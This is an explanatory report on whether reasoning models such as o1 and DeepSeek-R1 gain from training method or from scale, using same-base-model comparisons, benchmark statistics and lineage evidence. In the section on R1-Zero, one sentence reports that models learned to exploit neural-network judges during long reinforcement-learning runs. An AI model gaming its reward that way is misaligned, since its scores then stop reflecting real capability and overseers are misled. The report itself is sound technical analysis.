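# Same-base-model comparisons: do reasoning models gain from method or from scale?

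## What is being compared, and why does a shared base model matter?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first prominent one, o1, in 2024, when its standard chat model was GPT-4o. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 2,500 expert-level questions. GPT-4o got 2.7% right and o1 got 8.0%.

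OpenAI probably built o1 from the same network as GPT-4o. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, calls GPT-4o the "likely predecessor" of o1. If the two models do share a starting point, a larger network or more text in the initial training cannot explain the threefold rise. The rise must then come from what OpenAI did to the network afterwards, or from how o1 works when answering a question. The Chinese company DeepSeek supplies a second such pair, its chat model V3 and its reasoning model R1. These pairs seem to show what the new training method adds without extra scale.

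### From base model to reasoning model

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they feed a neural network a very large amount of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make it as good as possible at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. The result is the base model, which continues text competently but makes a poor assistant, because a question in ordinary text is often followed by another question instead of an answer.

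Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good replies and train the network to imitate the replies. The network still learns by predicting the next token, but on far less text, which the developers choose for its form. For a chat model, they commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the network writes its own replies and is trained to write ones that get higher scores, based on people's preferences.

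Reasoning training applies reinforcement learning to something easier to measure. Take a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes an attempt, a program compares the final answer with the key, and the attempt earns a reward r of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then makes successful attempts more probable and failed ones less so. In the simplest version of this family, known as policy gradient methods, each attempt y at a problem x moves the parameters in proportion to

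(r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that attempt, ∇ is the direction of change that would raise it fastest, and b is the model's average reward on the problem. A rare success therefore moves the network a good deal. A problem that the model always solves, or never solves, does not move it at all, because r and b are then equal.

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before answering, such as a plan, a calculation, a check or a second attempt. Each token takes computation to produce, so a longer chain applies more computation to the question. It also lets the model store partial results. Users could already get older chat models to produce chains of thought by asking them to work step by step. But Epoch AI notes in a primer on reasoning models that models such as the original GPT-4 gained less and less from longer chains when prompting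 was the only tool. Reinforcement learning changed this. According to the same primer, DeepSeek rewarded R1 only for correct final answers, not for good intermediate steps, and the model still developed long, useful chains.

### The pair as a natural experiment

The ideal experiment would give reasoning training to one of two copies of a base model, then test both under identical conditions. Outsiders can rarely do this with a leading company's model. They have something closer to a natural experiment, in which events outside the researcher's control produce two groups that differ mainly in one respect. The textbook example is John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854. Two companies supplied water to houses on the same streets, and customers of the one that drew its water from a sewage-laden stretch of the Thames died at a much higher rate.

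In experimental terms, the dirty water was the treatment and the households with cleaner water were the control. A confounder is another difference between the groups that also affects the outcome. If the first company had served mostly the poor, poverty might have accounted for some of the deaths. With language models, reasoning training is the treatment, the chat model is the control and the benchmark score is the outcome. Sharing a base model, like sharing a street, removes confounders such as the size of the network, its architecture and the text the base learned from.

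A same-base comparison resembles Snow's London study only in part. Snow had many thousands of households, whereas a same-base pair has one model on each side, so any oddity in either model affects the result. OpenAI also chose which network to train further, rather than leaving it to chance, and decided whether the result was worth releasing. It would probably never have released a reasoning model that failed to beat the chat model built on the same base. The control can also receive some of the treatment, because developers train ordinary models on correct chains of thought from reasoning models. Epoch AI suspects that this explains the good mathematics results of the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok-3. When the chat model has been trained this way, the gap between the two models is smaller than the full effect of reasoning training.

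### Two changes at once

Some notation keeps the possible causes apart. Let S(B, P, T) be a model's score on a given benchmark, where B is the base model, P the post-training and T the test-time compute, meaning the computation spent on answering. The chat model has post-training P₀ and spends T₀; the reasoning model has P₁ and spends T₁. The gap within the pair is

S(B, P₁, T₁) − S(B, P₀, T₀)

B is the same in both terms, so a difference in bases cannot cause the gap, though the size of the gap may still depend on B if some bases respond to reasoning training better than others. But P and T have both changed. Phan and colleagues found that all the reasoning models they tested generated significantly more tokens than the non-reasoning models. So o1 differs from GPT-4o both in its training and in the number of tokens it generates for each question.

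One might hope to split the gap into a part for training and a part for longer thinking. An example with invented scores shows the difficulty:

| | Short answers (T₀) | Long answers (T₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat post-training (P₀) | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Reasoning training (P₁) | 4.0% | 8.0% |

Training accounts for 1 point of the 5-point gap if we add it before the extra length, and for 4.5 points if we add it after. Length accounts for the rest in each case. Both calculations are correct. Training alone adds 1 point and length alone adds half a point, but the other 3.5 points appear only when the two are combined, because the training makes the extra length useful. Epoch AI's remark about the original GPT-4 suggests that real models behave at least somewhat like this.

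Published comparisons often fill in only the top left and bottom right cells of such a table. Some models have a thinking mode, a setting that switches the long chain of thought on or off. Testers can use it to fill in a third cell, because it changes T without changing the trained network.

Using this notation also means assuming that the prompt, tools and grading are the same for both models. Testers can usually, but not always, arrange this. Phan and colleagues set temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of tokens, to 0 wherever they could, but o1 accepted only a temperature of 1.

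### Which scale does a shared base hold fixed?

"Scale" can refer to three quantities. Pretraining compute, the traditional meaning, is the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining. RL compute is the compute used in the reinforcement learning part of reasoning training, including generating the attempts that the program marks. Test-time compute is the compute used to answer a question, and it grows with the number of tokens written and the number of attempts made.

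A shared base fixes pretraining compute, but not RL compute or test-time compute. The chat model gets little or no RL compute, and the reasoning model gets more. For the first generation of reasoning models, that amount seems to have been modest. Epoch AI thinks that the reasoning models it examined, including o1, most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. An estimate that Epoch AI cites for R1 puts the reinforcement learning at about $1 million, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining one model. Test-time compute also rises, but a shared base makes the increase easier to measure. Two models with the same network do roughly the same arithmetic per token, so the ratio of their token counts is a fair estimate of the ratio of their test-time compute, although very long chains take somewhat more compute per token.

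A gap between o1 and GPT-4o would thus be evidence of a gain without more pretraining, though the gain could still come from more computation elsewhere.

### The two benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI made Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly 1,000 specialists from over 500 institutions wrote its questions, attracted by a $500,000 prize pool and the offer of co-authorship. The public set has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, with an emphasis on mathematics, and the makers keep a further set private. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options. The rest require a short exact answer, which another language model checks against the answer key. About 14% of the questions include an image. Phan and colleagues meant the exam to outlast older academic tests such as MMLU, on which leading models already scored above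 90%. They asked for questions that could not be answered with a web search, and accepted only those that several leading models had failed to answer correctly. They thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. In November 2026 the top score on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard was 54.8%.

FrontierMath is narrower and harder. Epoch AI developed it with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The original set had 350 problems, 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version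 to address errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338 problems, 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Earlier scores are based on the uncorrected problems.

A model answers a FrontierMath problem by submitting a short Python function that returns a definite object, often an integer or a symbolic expression. It may run code along the way. Nearly all the problems are unpublished, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours and the hardest several days, so the benchmark looked likely to stay difficult for longer than it did. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's figure of 97.6% for its model GPT-6 Astra on the corrected Tier 4, which matches 40 right answers on the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. FrontierMath can still be informative about o1 and GPT-4o because it was very hard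 for models of their time.

### How precise is a score?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its makers might have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics. If the questions are independent draws from a large pool and each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

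SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the proportion correct and n the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side. For GPT-4o on Humanity's Last Exam, p is 0.027 and n is 2,500, so the standard error is 0.32 percentage points and the interval is 2.7% ± 0.64. The same sum for o1 gives 8.0% ± 1.06. Scale Labs lists entries of 2.72 ± 0.64 and 7.96 ± 1.06, which agree with both.

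The simplest way to estimate the standard error of the gap between two models is to take the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. That gives 0.63 points here, and an interval of about 4.1 to 6.5 around the gap of 5.3. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question instead, which narrows the interval when they tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. With either method, chance in which questions were sampled does not explain o1's lead.

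FrontierMath scores are less precise because the benchmark has fewer problems. A model that scores 10% has a standard error of 1.8 points on the 285 private problems of the corrected Tiers 1–3, and a standard error of 4.7 points on the 41 private problems of Tier 4. The formula is also unreliable for very low scores. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that solves nothing, although zero out of 285 is compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

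The formula also doesn't account for bias in how the makers chose the questions. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero on their test are not strong evidence of progress, because a model will get some answers right by chance.

### What forecasters need to know

If reasoning training is just a method that improves any good base model once, at little cost, then o1 was a one-time gain. Competitors could copy it within months, and later progress would fall back to whatever pace pretraining allows. If the gain instead keeps growing with RL compute, o1 was the start of a new trend, and forecasters have to estimate how quickly performance improves with compute and how long companies can afford to keep adding more. Epoch AI took the second view early in 2025, reasoning that R1's reinforcement learning had cost so little that raising such budgets by a few orders of magnitude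 should soon bring much better results. In the same essay, it gave odds of roughly 3 in 5 that by the end of 2027 an AI would prove arbitrary theorems better than top human mathematicians.

A gain that comes mostly from test-time compute has different consequences, because someone pays for it again with every question. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom the essay quotes, argued that a large shift of spending toward test-time compute could upset the software-like economics of AI companies, in which development is expensive but serving each extra customer is cheap. He argued that this might also leave more room for smaller firms. Epoch AI doubted that the balance would shift so far.

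Even a clean estimate of the gain from Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath would cover only closed questions with checkable answers. Problems in both tests have short answers that can be marked automatically, and reasoning training uses the same kind of problem to supply its reward. Epoch AI describes this as a selection bias in benchmarks generally, which favour the tasks at which reasoning models excel. OpenAI reportedly found minimal improvement in personal writing and text editing from GPT-4o to o1-preview, the early version of o1.

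## Was o1 really trained from GPT-4o?

o1 was probably trained from GPT-4o, but this is an inference. OpenAI does not disclose which base model each reasoning model was trained from, according to *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, an attempt by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to reconstruct how the models are related. Outsiders have to work from training dates, prices, staff remarks and, since November 2026, some pretraining measurements that OpenAI has published. The evidence is fairly good for o1 but weaker for its successor, o3, partly because OpenAI gave that name to two different models.

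### What OpenAI has stated

OpenAI's system card for o1, the safety report released with the model, describes pretraining on public web data, scientific literature, material from commercial partners and datasets built in-house, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning (OpenAI, 2024). Its section on data and training does not name an earlier model as the starting point. OpenAI does write in the card that "the base model remained the same", but this compares a near-final checkpoint of o1 (a saved state of the network) with later releases of o1, so it is not evidence about whether o1 was trained from GPT-4o.

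OpenAI compares o1 with GPT-4o. Its launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, reports that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, while GPT-4o scored 12%. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a similar gap on Codeforces, a site that rates programmers by their contest results. GPT-4o reached a rating of 808, o1-preview 1258 and o1 1673, which the paper attributes to "the effectiveness of reinforcement learning". That conclusion makes most sense if the models share a base, because better pretraining could otherwise explain part of the gap. But a company would compare a new model with its current flagship whether or not they shared a base.

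OpenAI was more explicit about o1-ioi, a version of o1 it prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. It wrote that it had resumed reinforcement learning "from the OpenAI o1 checkpoint". The extra training on programming problems raised the Codeforces rating from 1673 to 1807, before OpenAI added any special procedure for choosing among attempts. By OpenAI's account, o1 and o1-ioi therefore share a base model, and o1-ioi had more reasoning training. OpenAI's paper gives no such starting point for o1 itself.

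### What the dates and scores imply

A model's knowledge cut-off is the date at which its training data end. OpenAI tested o1 on Codeforces contests and wrote that all of them took place after the cut-off for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The earliest contest listed was on 23 December 2023, so o1's data end before then. GPT-4o's cut-off also falls in late 2023. These dates make it unlikely that OpenAI built o1 on a network trained on data from 2024, but they are also consistent with a different base model, GPT-4 Turbo, the flagship before GPT-4o.

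Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, so tests of factual recall offer a rougher clue to its base model. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, OpenAI reported 38% correct for GPT-4o, 42% for o1-preview and 47% for o1. The smaller GPT-4o mini and o1-mini scored 9% and 7%. Each reasoning model scores close to the chat model of its own size, as expected if the two share a base model.

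The 9-point rise from GPT-4o to o1 is much larger than its standard error, which is about 1.1 points by Miller's formula. If OpenAI's figures for right and wrong answers are shares of all questions, o1 left about 9% unanswered and GPT-4o about 1%, so more frequent guessing doesn't explain the rise. Longer thinking may help a model recall a fact it has only partly learned, but additional pretraining would also raise the score.

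The AI Futures Project concluded from cut-off dates and prices that o1 is GPT-4o with reasoning training. It reasoned that models with similar prices are probably similar in size. Prices are the weaker evidence, because the group itself estimated that GPT-4.5 was only about five times as large as GPT-4o, although OpenAI charged roughly 15 times as much for its output. Epoch AI's phrase "likely predecessor" is about as strong a claim as this evidence supports.

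### What could differ even on a shared network

Suppose that OpenAI did start from GPT-4o's network. It may have continued pretraining on more mathematics and code before the reasoning training began. Developers often call this stage mid-training. Strictly, it produces a new base model, and the AI Futures Project counts a network refreshed in this way as one. If B is GPT-4o's base and B′ the updated one, the gap between the two models becomes

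S(B′, P₁, T₁) − S(B, P₀, T₀) = [S(B′, P₁, T₁) − S(B, P₁, T₁)] + [S(B, P₁, T₁) − S(B, P₀, T₀)]

The first bracket is the gain from the additional pretraining, and the second is the gain that a same-base comparison is meant to isolate. Outsiders cannot separate them, because S(B, P₁, T₁) is the score of a model that OpenAI may never have built. An unchanged cut-off date doesn't rule out additional pretraining, since OpenAI could add any number of textbooks and contest problems from before 2023 without changing the date.

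The o1 system card is ambiguous about whether o1 was trained from GPT-4o. OpenAI lists "reasoning data and scientific literature" as key components of the public data on which it pretrained o1. GPT-4o may already have been trained on that data, or OpenAI may have added it for o1.

New data for supervised fine-tuning would not change the base model, but it could still pass on some benefit from another model's pretraining. The AI Futures Project believes that OpenAI has its strongest models attempt hard problems many times, takes, for instance, the most common answer out of 1,000, and then trains other models on the results. If a larger model produced those examples, some of the smaller model's gain would come from the larger one's pretraining. OpenAI also trained o1 to write and run code, which could matter on FrontierMath, where models may run code as they work.

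### Which GPT-4o?

Epoch AI and OpenAI compared o1 with different versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI released versions in May, August and November 2024. Epoch AI used the November version in its headline comparison and noted that the two earlier ones score differently. Both earlier versions got around 49% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and around 49% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. OpenAI's launch post for o1 dates from September 2024, so its GPT-4o must be one of the earlier versions.

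None of the GPT-4o versions is clearly the right control. The May version had the least time to benefit from OpenAI's work on reasoning, but OpenAI may have since improved its chat training in ways that also went into o1. The November version came out between o1-preview and o1, late enough for OpenAI to have trained it on a reasoning model's chains of thought, as xAI may have done with Grok-3. Even a small effect on scores would matter. On Humanity's Last Exam, o1 led GPT-4o by 5.3 points, so a control that scored one point higher would remove nearly a fifth of the lead.

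### The two models called o3

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, said in February 2025 that it would not release the model separately, and then released a model called o3 in April. The AI Futures Project quotes the testers behind ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, as saying that the public model differed from the one they had tested in December. Reports of o3 scores should therefore include the date.

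The clues favour GPT-4o as the base of the earlier model. In its competitive programming paper, OpenAI tested an early checkpoint of o3 on contests from 23 December 2023 onward, and wrote that all of them came after the end of o3's training data. If *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) is right that GPT-4.1's training data ends on 31 May 2024, this excludes GPT-4.1, although the same table wrongly gives GPT-4.5 a Llama licence. OpenAI attributed the early o3's Codeforces rating of 2724 to "further RL training". This suggests that o3 continued from o1, or at least from the same base, but OpenAI could have written the same about a new base that received more reinforcement learning. The AI Futures Project also considered GPT-4.5 as a base for the December model, but thought it less likely because of press rumours and because training so large a model would have taken a great deal of compute in a short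 time.

OpenAI may have trained o3 from a newer base model, GPT-4.1. The paper's olympiad results came from a newer version of o3 with "additional fresher training data". OpenAI wrote that the olympiad, held in September 2024, still fell after that version's cut-off, which is consistent with GPT-4.1, whose data runs to May 2024. The AI Futures Project guesses that GPT-4.1 turned out well and was cheap to run, so OpenAI gave it reasoning training and released the result as o3. The fresher data could instead have been new problems for reinforcement learning, although the group doubts that post-training can move a model's knowledge cut-off. Epoch AI considers both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 plausible bases for o3, and says that its pairing of GPT-4o with o3 is probably its most speculative.

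GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 may differ less as possible base models than they appear to. Michelle Pokrass and Josh McGrath of OpenAI said on the Latent Space podcast episode *GPT 4.1* (2025) that the small mini and nano versions had new pretraining, but the full-size model was "a new mid train". OpenAI had apparently taken an older pretrained network and trained it further. GPT-4o's is the obvious candidate, though they did not name it. They also spoke of carrying over some of GPT-4.5's strengths, such as following instructions well. If the released o3 came from GPT-4.1, its network may therefore descend from GPT-4o's, with an unknown amount of extra training in between and perhaps some influence from the larger GPT-4.5.

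Subliminal learning, which once seemed to support this descent, is poor evidence that two models have a common origin. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another's traits by training on outputs that have nothing to do with those traits. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 can pass on a liking for an animal through lists of numbers, which looked like a sign that both had started from the same initial parameters. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found such transfer between small open models with different initial parameters, and even between models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, which are different sizes and so cannot have the same initial parameters.

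### What the pretraining losses add

Pretraining loss measures how poorly a network predicts text that it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured all of them on one fixed sample from its own codebase. Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Outsiders can therefore use it to learn about the base model beneath a reasoning model.

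*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. This fits a shared base but does not establish one, because loss changed so little across OpenAI's bases in those years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points to the small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Cotra and colleagues estimate that loss fell by an average of about 0.022 a year up to early 2026, on the logarithmic scale that OpenAI used. At that rate, a base that OpenAI had refreshed after a year could easily look unchanged.

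The losses are better evidence about scale. o3's base model, whichever it was, seems to have been hardly better than GPT-4o's at predicting OpenAI's code. This is also evidence against GPT-4.5 as the base, since GPT-4.5 was the main exception to the flat trend. However, OpenAI acknowledged that the sample was small, and a test on code could miss an improvement in another subject, such as chemistry.

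### o3-mini and the smaller models

GPT-4o is probably the wrong control for o3-mini. The AI Futures Project places the mini reasoning models on small bases such as GPT-4o mini, with distillation from larger models. *LiveCodeBench Pro* lists a cut-off of 30 September 2023 for o3-mini, which is consistent with a base from the GPT-4o generation. Its successor, o4-mini, has the same cut-off as GPT-4.1 mini, 31 May 2024. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss* mentions that o4-mini uses the same tokenizer (the scheme for cutting text into tokens) as GPT-4o, so a shared tokenizer doesn't show that two models share a base.

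The claims about lineage therefore have quite different standing:

| Model | Likeliest starting point | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | o1 | Stated by OpenAI |
| GPT-4.1, full size | An older network, probably GPT-4o's | Mid-training stated by OpenAI staff; GPT-4o inferred |
| o1 | GPT-4o's base | Inferred from OpenAI's documents; outsiders agree |
| o3, December 2024 | GPT-4o's base | Inferred from OpenAI's documents; outsiders' best guess |
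| o3, April 2025 | GPT-4.1's base | Outsiders' inference; Epoch AI also finds GPT-4o plausible |
| o3-mini | GPT-4o mini's base | Outsiders' inference |

### If the base is the same, updated or new

If o1 uses the same base model as GPT-4o, the first bracket in the equation above is zero, and the whole gap comes from post-training and test-time compute.

If OpenAI updated the base slightly, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 probably overstates the gain from reasoning training. Epoch AI's ceiling of 20% on o1's extra training compute does not tightly limit this error, because a small amount of well-chosen mathematics could raise a mathematics score far more than the same amount of ordinary web text. One could still conclude that o1 improved without a large increase in pretraining, but not that reinforcement learning and longer thinking produced the whole improvement.

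If o1 was trained from a new base, comparing it with GPT-4o is an ordinary comparison between two models, and similar pretraining losses are the main reason to think that scale played little part. For the o3 of April 2025, it makes sense to compute the gap against both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The difference between the results would show how much depends on which base o3 used, though some of it would come from GPT-4.1's own post-training. DeepSeek's pair doesn't require this guesswork, because the company has documented how it built R1 from V3's base.

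## What differs between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1?

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained both R1 and an experimental model called R1-Zero "on top of DeepSeek-V3-Base", from which it also made the chat model V3. The post-training of V3 and R1 differs in more than the use of reinforcement learning. V3 had some reinforcement learning too, and DeepSeek fine-tuned it on the output of an early reasoning model. R1 learned partly from text that V3 had written. R1-Zero's post-training was only reinforcement learning, so it gives a better idea of what the method adds.

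V3-Base is a mixture-of-experts network, which contains many parallel blocks and runs only a few of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model's knowledge cut-off is July 2024. R1 here means the original January 2025 release, which DeepSeek updated that May.

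### From V3-Base to V3

DeepSeek trained V3 in the conventional order, with supervised fine-tuning on 1.5 million examples and then reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used the same algorithm that DeepSeek later used for R1, and some of the rewards came from fixed rules, such as whether a final answer matched the answer key. V3 therefore had a little reasoning training. All of its post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

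### From V3-Base to R1-Zero

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base. It used a short template that required the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each in its own pair of tags, without specifying how to reason. The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. The accuracy reward was for correct answers, which on programming problems meant code that passed a set of test cases. The format reward was for putting the reasoning inside its tags. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

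The algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the current model writes a group of G answers, which earn rewards r₁ to r_G. GRPO then gives answer i an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The numerator is (r − b) from the simple policy gradient method described earlier, where b is the group's average reward. Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard questions on a common scale. DeepSeek used groups of 16. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and the reward depends only on accuracy, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87.

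Training then adjusts the network to increase the following quantity, averaged over the group:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D_KL

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated network, divided by its probability under the network that generated it. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive to change it by a large factor in one update. D_KL measures how far the network has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the network could move far from V3-Base over the whole run. An older algorithm, PPO, estimates the baseline with a second network about as large as the first, but GRPO doesn't need one.

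The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for about 5.3 million attempts in total. DeepSeek limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens at first and raised the limit to 65,536 after step 8,200, when both accuracy and length jumped. Over the run, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### From V3-Base to R1

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages.

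R1's training began with a small set of "cold-start" examples. To make them, DeepSeek had R1-Zero attempt thousands of problems and kept the attempts that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. V3 also tidied the reasoning and the summaries. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning much as it had for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.

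The resulting model wrote most of the data for the third stage. DeepSeek had it answer a large set of questions several times each and kept only the correct answers, about 600,000. DeepSeek added roughly 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, some of them from V3's own fine-tuning data. It then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the combined set. The last stage was 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct reasoning. The final 400 steps also rewarded answers that a model of human preferences scored highly.

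Guo and colleagues report scores after each stage. IFEval, in the last column, tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

| Model after each stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base fine-tuned on cold-start examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| V3-Base fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
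| The same model after more reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% |

The model in the third row did about as well on the AIME as R1-Zero, which is surprising because it had undergone no reinforcement learning itself. DeepSeek had started again from V3-Base and trained it to imitate answers from a model that had undergone reinforcement learning. The examples came to about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the amount of text used in pretraining. So reinforcement learning was needed to discover this way of reasoning, at least in DeepSeek's procedure, but another copy of the same base could then learn nearly all of it by supervised fine-tuning.

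### The scores of the four models

A supplement to the paper compares V3-Base with the three models built from it. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU academic test. A dash means DeepSeek gives no score.

| Benchmark | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | – | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | – | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
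| SimpleQA | 20.1% | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | 75.9% | 68.9% | 84.0% |
| IFEval | 58.6% | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

R1 leads V3 by 40.6 points on the 2024 AIME. The contest has only 30 problems, so by Miller's formula the standard error of each score could be as high as 7 to 9 points. That lead is still too large to be chance, but the 1.9-point difference between R1-Zero and R1 is small enough to be.

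Test questions may also have leaked into the training data, because the contest took place before V3-Base's knowledge cut-off. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared any run of ten words with a test question, but acknowledges that this would miss a paraphrase. It also tested both models on the 2025 contest, which took place after they were trained. V3 averaged 3.3 out of 15 (22%) and R1 averaged 11.3 (75%), a gap that was, if anything, wider than on the earlier contest.

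The gain on SWE-bench Verified is much smaller. R1-Zero is barely ahead of V3, and R1's 7-point lead appeared only after the later stages, which included data on program repair. DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take so long to run. Training on mathematics and programming contests evidently did little to improve the repair of large programs. The small gain also makes it less likely that R1 is better for some general reason, such as a hidden improvement in the base model.

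On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, R1 scored 30.1% and V3 scored 24.9%, although R1 had no additional pretraining. This is a relative gain of 21%, similar to o1's 23% gain over GPT-4o. R1-Zero improved by even more over V3-Base, although its reinforcement learning was on reasoning problems and not on obscure facts. Reasoning training can apparently improve recall by this much on its own, so o1's lead need not have come from additional pretraining and is weak evidence that it had a different base from GPT-4o.

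### Why R1-Zero is the better test of reinforcement learning

R1-Zero differs from V3-Base only by reinforcement learning, which used no worked examples from people or other models. The 62-point rise on the AIME during that training therefore compares the same network before and after. In the notation used earlier, B stays the same, P changes from no post-training to reinforcement learning alone, and T changes because the model learns to write longer answers. R1's post-training also includes human editing, rewriting by V3, 200,000 general examples and a model of human preferences, any of which could affect a score.

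These additions seem to have mattered little for hard reasoning. R1-Zero matches R1 on the AIME and beats it on GPQA Diamond, so R1's lead over V3 on those tests doesn't depend on the additions. They mattered a good deal on MMLU-Pro, where R1-Zero scored 7 points below V3 and R1 scored 8 points above it. Reinforcement learning alone did not beat ordinary chat training on this broad academic test, so R1's lead there must come partly from the fine-tuning or from combining it with reinforcement learning.

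The comparison with V3-Base also has a weakness, because some of the rise from 15.6% may be due to R1-Zero learning to present its answers properly. A base model has not been trained to answer in a required format, and a grading program will mark a correct solution wrong if it cannot find the final answer. DeepSeek does not report how much of the rise this explains. The base model's score with a few solved examples in its prompt would have been a fairer starting point, but the supplement does not include one for the AIME.

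Comparing R1-Zero with V3 avoids this problem, since DeepSeek had trained both to give answers. But it shows the effect of replacing chat training with reinforcement learning, whereas a company deciding whether to adopt the method would want to know what it adds to a finished chat model. R1-Zero was also a poor assistant, as its IFEval score suggests, and R1 is closer to what such a company would release. V3 and R1 are therefore the natural pair for comparing products, though they isolate the method's effect less cleanly.

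### A control that had some of the treatment

DeepSeek generated the reasoning examples for V3's fine-tuning with what the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model". This model predates the released R1, since V3 came out first and helped produce the released R1's training data. V3 is therefore a control that already had some reasoning training, as Grok-3 may be, so the gap between V3 and R1 may understate the effect of that training.

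DeepSeek does not identify the base of the early model that served as the teacher. DeepSeek-V2.5, the company's previous chat model, appears in the same part of the technical report, but as the student in a distillation experiment, not as the teacher's base. The base could have been a V2-generation model, because Guo and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning had worked well on a 230-billion-parameter model from that family. It could also have been V3-Base, and the control is contaminated in either case.

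The V2.5 experiment gives some idea of how large the effect could be. DeepSeek fine-tuned V2.5 once on ordinary short solutions and once on examples distilled from the early R1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the distilled version scored 83.2%, while the ordinary one scored 74.6% with answers about half as long. This 8.6-point gap is larger than the 7.1-point gap between V3 (90.2%) and R1 (97.3%) on the same test. V3 was a stronger model with less room to improve, so distillation probably helped it less, but the effect may not have been negligible.

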